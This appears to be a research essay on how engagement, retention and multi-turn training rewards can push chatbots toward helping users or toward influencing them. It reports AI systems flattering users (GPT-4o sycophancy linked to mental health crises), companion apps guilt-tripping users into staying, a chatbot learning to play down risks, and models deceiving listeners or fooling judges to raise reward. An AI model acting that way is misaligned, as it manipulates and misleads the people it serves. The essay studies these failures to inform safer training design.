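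OpenAI described the behaviour of the March version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was also sycophantic. They add that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about the last couple of updates. OpenAI kept the March version partly because it was better at maths, science and coding. An undesirable trait can survive selection when the model that has it is useful in other ways.

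The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Some of the people most affected came back every day for hours, so complaints are an incomplete safeguard. These cases don't establish how often the model caused a crisis.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even if A/B tests looked good. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company was therefore still targeting retention after learning that this could reward sycophancy.

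*Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, adds that people inside the company credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, when only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. The company officially cited falling traffic, but people briefed on the decision said it had also found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. By then a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, breakdowns and a killing.

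### When longer sessions and retention disagree

Companies that measure engagement must choose what to count, and different measures can favour opposite behaviour. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what companion apps do when someone says goodbye. GPT-4o played users on six popular apps and ended 1,200 conversations with a farewell. In 37% of cases, the app replied with one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

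In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They also said they were more likely to stop using the app and criticize it to others.

A company that selected chatbots by session length would favour these tactics, while one that selected by 30-day retention might reject them, if people acted on their intention to leave. This is an advantage of a longer horizon, and it matches the Chai results, where the reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. But people often say they will quit something and then don't, and the experiments didn't follow anyone for a month.

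It isn't clear where the tactics came from. Designers could have written them into a character's instructions, or a model could have learned them from fiction or from training on engagement. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. That explains why a company might keep such a tactic, whatever its origin.

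### Does retention measure value?

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. This defence is reasonable, since people stop using products that waste their time, and retention also reflects disappointments that come too late to affect a rating. On Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, so at least some engagement depends on ordinary quality. Some GPT-4o users, including a man who credits it with talking him out of suicide, also say that it helped them a great deal.

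Dependence also raises retention and engagement. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may harm people, or people who are already struggling may use it more, but in either case high usage isn't good evidence that someone is doing well.

An average can also hide rare harms. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI found signs of possible psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and of unusually strong emotional attachment in 0.15%. Suppose a new version makes that 0.15% visit every day instead of every other day, while everyone else still visits every other day. The average number of daily users would rise by 0.15%. A test with Chai's margin of error would not detect this increase, but on a platform like Kuaishou, where a 0.1% increase is significant,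 it could affect which version is chosen. As a company tests on more users, dependence among a smaller share of them can influence its choice.

Researchers could separate value from dependence by switching users between versions. They would give version A to one random group and version B to another for three months, then move half of each group to the other version. Here are made-up weekly return rates after the switch, under two extreme explanations of why A retains more people:

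| First three months | After the switch | If A is simply more useful | If A has made its users dependent on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 60% | 60% |
| A | B | 50% | 60% |
| B | A | 60% | 50% |
| B | B | 50% | 50% |

An ordinary A/B test produces only the first and last rows, which are the same under both explanations. The middle rows differ because people's behaviour depends on the version they have now if A is more useful, but on the version they had before if A has changed them. The researchers would have to track everyone who started, including people who left during the first three months, to keep the groups comparable.

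The results would rarely be this clean. People who had become attached to A in particular might return to B less often than people who had always used B. The earlier version's effect also isn't necessarily bad, since people might have learned to ask better questions by using A.

The study would therefore need measures from outside the product, such as whether people finished the work they wanted help with, how they slept, and how much time they spent with friends. Participants should also say at the start how much they would like to be using the chatbot in three months. If only A's users ended up far above their targets, and they were no better off than B's users by the other measures, A's higher retention would be a reason not to release it.

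OpenAI unintentionally carried out one part of this design when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested so strongly that it quickly restored the old model for paying users. But there was no comparable group that had spent the previous months with a different model, so the protests can't show whether people missed a better product or had come to need the one they had.

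## Whether multi-turn training can help users without rewarding influence

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cover letter and forgets to say which job it is for. If the chatbot guesses, its reply gets a rating of 0.6, and its next reply gets 0.5 because it has to repair a letter for the wrong job. If it asks her which job, its reply gets 0.4 because she still has no letter, but its next reply gets 0.9. Training with a one-turn horizon favours guessing, 0.6 to 0.4, while training with a two-turn horizon adds both ratings and favours asking, 1.3 to 1.1.

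Asking the question loses 0.2 points now but gains 0.4 later, and slowly influencing the user is rewarded in the same way. A single-turn objective discourages both because it includes only the immediate loss. An overseer could still encourage the question by rating it highly straight away, as in MONA, but only if she foresees the benefit.

The benefit also depends on whether users answer the question. If a share q of them do, and the others leave the chatbot no better off than after a guess, asking earns an average of 0.9 + 0.4q over two turns. That exceeds 1.1 only if more than half of users answer. Phan and colleagues found 13 recurring user behaviours in real conversations, including failing to answer clarifying questions properly, gradually shifting the goal, and judging replies by criteria the user never mentions.

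### How much chatbots lose over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models perform when a user gives an instruction in pieces. The researchers split up instructions from existing tests of skills such as programming, maths and summarizing, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at the start. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they got the same pieces in a single message, so the rewording involved in splitting the instructions wasn't the main cause of the drop.

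The models could often still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Their performance in the best tenth of attempts fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and stick to their wrong answers. Repeating everything the user had said so far at each turn raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it got with the full instruction.

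The models guessed too early, as we would expect from single-turn training given the cover-letter example. But the experiment compared finished models, so it doesn't show that their training horizon caused this.

Newer models still have the problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated users who also revised earlier details and switched to related tasks. After six such changes, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on maths problems, from 80% to 71% on database queries and from 65% to 57% on searches. It also fell from 86% to 80% on coding, a difference of only three of the 50 problems. A few other models scored zero on coding, at least partly because they used up their allowance of tool calls. These percentages aren't comparable with the 39% from 2025, since the conversations and most of the tasks were different.

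Access to a search tool doesn't remove the performance loss either, according to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026). But at least one model in that study kept nearly all its single-turn performance, so the loss isn't inevitable.

### Training on what happens next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to take later turns into account. For each candidate reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for up to w further turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. With w = 0, only the reply itself counts. The score has three parts:

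$$R = \text{task success} - \text{length penalty} + \text{engagement}$$

The measure of task success depends on the job. For coding, it can be whether the code passes its tests. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1. Another language model scores the conversation from 0 to 1 for how engaging and interactive it is.

One of their examples closely matches the cover letter. A user wanted a program to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that made several choices the user hadn't asked for, and another asked about those choices. A model judging immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies got a task score of zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the reward included two or three later turns, the question scored much higher.

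In simulated tests, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained this way did better than the same model instructed to ask questions. Its accuracy in maths was 16.5%, compared with 12.5%, and 13% of its programs passed their tests, compared with 11%. On document writing, longer windows generally gave better results than w = 0. Wu and colleagues recommend w = 2 as a good balance between benefit and computation, which means that a horizon of about three turns produced much of the gain.

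The team then had 201 people write a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. Ratings of the trained model rose later in the conversation, while ratings of the original fell. The rise could mean that the documents were improving or that people were becoming easier to please. The time saved favours the first explanation, since a chatbot that had learned to keep people engaged for its own sake would probably have taken more of their time. The study didn't measure whether anyone's preferences changed.

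The trained model also asked too many questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

Suh and colleagues ran the fairest test of the horizon, comparing single-turn and multi-turn training with the same judges, scoring rules and learning algorithm. Multi-turn training consistently matched or beat single-turn training only when the simulated user was human-like enough. Single-turn training had the advantage that it could use real conversations up to the reply being scored, while multi-turn training had to simulate most of the conversation. A longer horizon with a poor simulator may therefore be no better than a short one with real data.

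*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models in five simulated settings, such as booking travel and solving riddles, and tested them in those and three others. Its best model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.57, compared with 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-4o, both now old. Training quickly collapsed when each turn got credit only for its own reward. In a guessing game, this method gives no credit to a question that narrows down the answer.

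Qian and colleagues got better results by discounting later rewards than by adding all rewards equally (0.57 against 0.51 for the larger model). Conversations could last 16 turns, but the best model received its last reward after an average of 6.6 turns. In these tasks, then, help led to rewards fairly quickly, and later rewards didn't need full weight.

Later results for the method are mixed. Bao and colleagues tested its credit assignment on booking tasks in which 40% of the customer's sentences were missing. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 69.0% for the untrained model. InfoPO, a 2026 method that rewards useful questions, reached 77.9%, and the team's own method reached 81.5%. On a set of retail tasks, all three methods beat the untrained model and scored within three points of each other.

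### When a middle horizon is safe

If helpful investments pay back sooner than harmful ones, a developer can choose a horizon between the two. Here are some made-up strategies, with break-even points from the same investment formula as before:

| Strategy | Cost per turn | Turns of effort | Later gain per turn | Pays from H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4, once | 2 |
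| Agree on an outline first | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Teach the user a method | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 13 |
| Slow influence | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Fast influence | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Flattery that pleases at once | none | 1 | none needed | 1 |

If slow influence is the only danger, any horizon from 13 to 15 turns rewards all three kinds of help and no harm. In general, let h be the shortest horizon at which all the help a developer wants pays off, and m the shortest at which any harmful influence does. A safe horizon exists only if

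$$h < m$$

and it then runs from h to m − 1. (This assumes that a strategy keeps paying at longer horizons. Clickbait pays only at short ones, so it raises the lower limit instead.)

Adding fast influence reduces m to 3. The developer can still train on two turns and get a model that asks clarifying questions, but any horizon long enough to reward agreeing on an outline also rewards fast influence. Adding flattery reduces m to 1, so every horizon rewards some form of influence.

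Even then, lengthening the horizon from one turn to two may be worthwhile. One-turn training already rewards flattery, and adding a second turn rewards the clarifying question without rewarding any new kind of influence in the table. For a developer, the relevant comparison is between the help and the influence that each extra turn adds.

It is plausible that help often earns reward sooner than influence does, because a chatbot can use a user's answer to its question on the next turn, while changing someone's tastes usually takes longer. The results from CollabLLM and UserRL fit this. But in the best-known harmful case, a 2024 study by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, a chatbot learned to play down risks in conversations of only two turns, where users who took the risky action came back pleased. And some of the most valuable help, such as teaching, is slow. As models get better at persuading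 people, they will probably need fewer turns to influence them, while the time it takes someone to learn algebra may not fall as fast. The range of horizons long enough to reward help but too short to reward influence is therefore likely to shrink.

### Where the reward comes from

The break-even points in the table assume that users supply the reward. If changing the user doesn't raise later rewards, influence doesn't increase total reward at any horizon.

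User approval offers no such protection. A user whose standards have fallen gives higher ratings, and the longer the horizon, the more of those ratings count. Users also can't penalize mistakes they don't notice. Naous and colleagues build this limit into their simulated users, whose hidden thoughts about a reply may consider only things a real user could observe. This makes the ratings more realistic, but training a chatbot on them doesn't discourage errors that users miss.

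Checking task success outside the conversation removes most of the problem. In the booking tasks, the reward depends on whether the agent made the right booking, which the user's mood can't change. This doesn't work if the user's wishes define the task. A chatbot rewarded for fulfilling the user's latest request can earn more reward by talking her into an easier one, much as the chatbot in the 2024 study steered users away from bookings it couldn't make. Judging it by her first request prevents this, but penalizes it for following a genuine change of mind.

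The simulation by Tack and colleagues suggests a way to avoid rewarding influence. Its users change their minds on a schedule set before the conversation starts, whatever the chatbot does. One might first ask for a restaurant in New York and later change that to Brooklyn. A chatbot trained with such users would be rewarded for following their changes of mind but not for causing them. Tack and colleagues built the simulation to test models, and nobody appears to have used it for training yet. The method also wouldn't work with real users, whose changes of mind depend on what the chatbot tells them.

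Most conversations have no result that a program can check, so developers often use an independent judge, either a person or another model. The judge's own standards don't change when the user's do. But a judge who reads the whole conversation also reads the user's thanks, and may give a higher score because she seems happy. Suppose a share s of the user's extra satisfaction gets into the judge's score. For the slow influence in the table, which costs 5 points and then gains half a point per turn, the net gains are:

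| Source of reward | H = 20 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | +2.5 | +42.5 |
| Judge, s = 20% | −3.5 | +4.5 |
| Judge, s = 10% | −4.25 | −0.25 |
| Task success, checked outside | −5 | −5 |

(All four rows assume that the reward counts the full cost of the worse replies.)

A judge only slightly swayed by the user's mood is good enough at 20 turns but not necessarily at 100. If the gains from influence last, any positive sway s lets influence raise total reward over a long enough horizon. A developer could reduce s by hiding the user's reactions from the judge, but the judge would then know less about whether the replies helped. The model can also raise its reward at any horizon by fooling the judge directly, for example with a confident mistake.

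CollabLLM combines these sources. Its task score for documents compares the result with an article that the researchers chose beforehand, so changing what the simulated user wants can't raise it. Influencing the user is more likely to raise the engagement score, because a user who has come to depend on the chatbot may look very engaged. If a chatbot raised that score from 0.5 to 0.9 without affecting the other two parts of the reward, it would gain 0.4 points, whether it used good questions or charm. The length penalty partly discourages needlessly long conversations.

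### Training against deception, and for persuasion

A long horizon can also help reduce harmful influence if the reward penalizes it. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) simulated four kinds of conversation between a speaker who knows certain facts and a listener who doesn't. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. The eight models they tested were deceptive in about 26% of turns, even when their instructions seemed harmless.

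Their measure, "belief misalignment", is how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after each message. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a house has a garage, and it has none. If the seller hints that it does and her estimate rises to 90%, her error rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the seller tells her the truth and her estimate falls to 10%, her error falls to 0.1. Both replies moved her belief by 0.4, so a measure of belief change would score them the same. If the seller avoids the subject, the buyer's error stays at 0.5, so the measure registers omissions too. Belief misalignment matched human judgements of deception better than the other measures the researchers tried.

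Multi-turn training with a reward against deception reduced deceptive behaviour by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the longer horizon. There is still a good reason to use a longer horizon, because small misleading hints can add up over a conversation and a developer may want to penalize the false belief the user ends up with as well as each hint.

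One of UserRL's training settings rewards the model for changing a simulated user's attitude to a claim. The smaller model scored 0.40 in this setting before training and between 0.45 and 0.58 afterwards, depending on how training assigned credit. The same training runs also taught it to ask about people's travel preferences. Multi-turn training can evidently teach a model to persuade people or to find out what they want, depending on the reward.

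Abdulhai and colleagues' approach works only when the truth is known. A developer can check whether a house has a garage, but no such fact determines how much praise someone should want or whether she should enjoy jazz. The method could therefore penalize false beliefs, but not most changes of taste. The listener in their simulations is also a language model that was deliberately made naive.

### When lasting influence is the purpose

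Tutoring and therapy are meant to change people, and short horizons are most limiting there because the benefit may take months to appear.

Suppose a maths chatbot can give either answers, which students rate 0.8 per turn, or hints, which they rate 0.5. If ratings are the reward, answers earn 8 points over ten turns and hints earn 5. Over 100 turns the gap grows to 30 points, so lengthening the horizon makes the problem worse. If the reward is instead a test that students take a week later without the chatbot, and 80% of those who got hints pass compared with 50% of those who got answers, training favours hints. This still rewards the chatbot for influencing students, but in a way they agreed to.

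A tutor could still raise test scores by making a student anxious about failing, and the test wouldn't detect the anxiety. The developer would have to measure it separately and ask students afterwards whether they accept how the tutor raised their scores.

Therapy is harder because the patient is usually the main source of evidence about whether it worked. A chatbot could learn to convince people that they feel better, or to lower their hopes until they are satisfied with very little. Outside evidence might include whether someone has gone back to work or sleeps through the night. The patient could also set goals at the start, but good therapy sometimes shows people that they had the wrong goals. The patient could revise them with a human clinician between chatbot sessions, so that the chatbot doesn't help choose the goals that determine its reward.

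Retention is a particularly bad reward for chatbots that teach students or treat patients, because a student who has learned the subject and a patient who has recovered will both use the chatbot less.

### Measuring help and influence at each horizon

To choose a horizon, a developer needs two measurements at each one, how much the chatbot helps and how far it shifts people's preferences. Most of the multi-turn studies above measured only help. The developer would train copies of one model that differ only in horizon, as in the simulator experiment described earlier, and then test them with people. The results might look like this, with made-up figures:

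| Training horizon | Tasks completed | Preference shift beyond a group with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2 points |
| 2 | 68% | 2 points |
| 4 | 71% | 3 points |
| 10 | 72% | 5 points |
| 20 | 72% | 12 points |

Here, increasing the horizon from one turn to two adds 8 percentage points of help and no measurable shift. Increasing it from two to four adds 3 percentage points of help and 1 point of shift. Turns beyond the fourth add a lot of influence and almost no help, so the developer should stop at two or four. If the shift were already 12 points at a horizon of one turn, she would have to change the reward instead.

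The developer should measure help by results that don't depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot, such as whether the letter got her an interview. If the chatbot is supposed to teach, the developer should also measure how well people do without it. Having users rate the same replies repeatedly, as in the study proposed for validating simulators, would measure how much their preferences shift. The developer should also ask users at the start which changes they would welcome, and count those separately, because some large shifts, such as a student coming to enjoy maths, don't need to be prevented.

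She would also need to check how much both results vary between people, and to repeat the tests for each new model, since a more persuasive model could produce the 12-point shift at a horizon of four turns.
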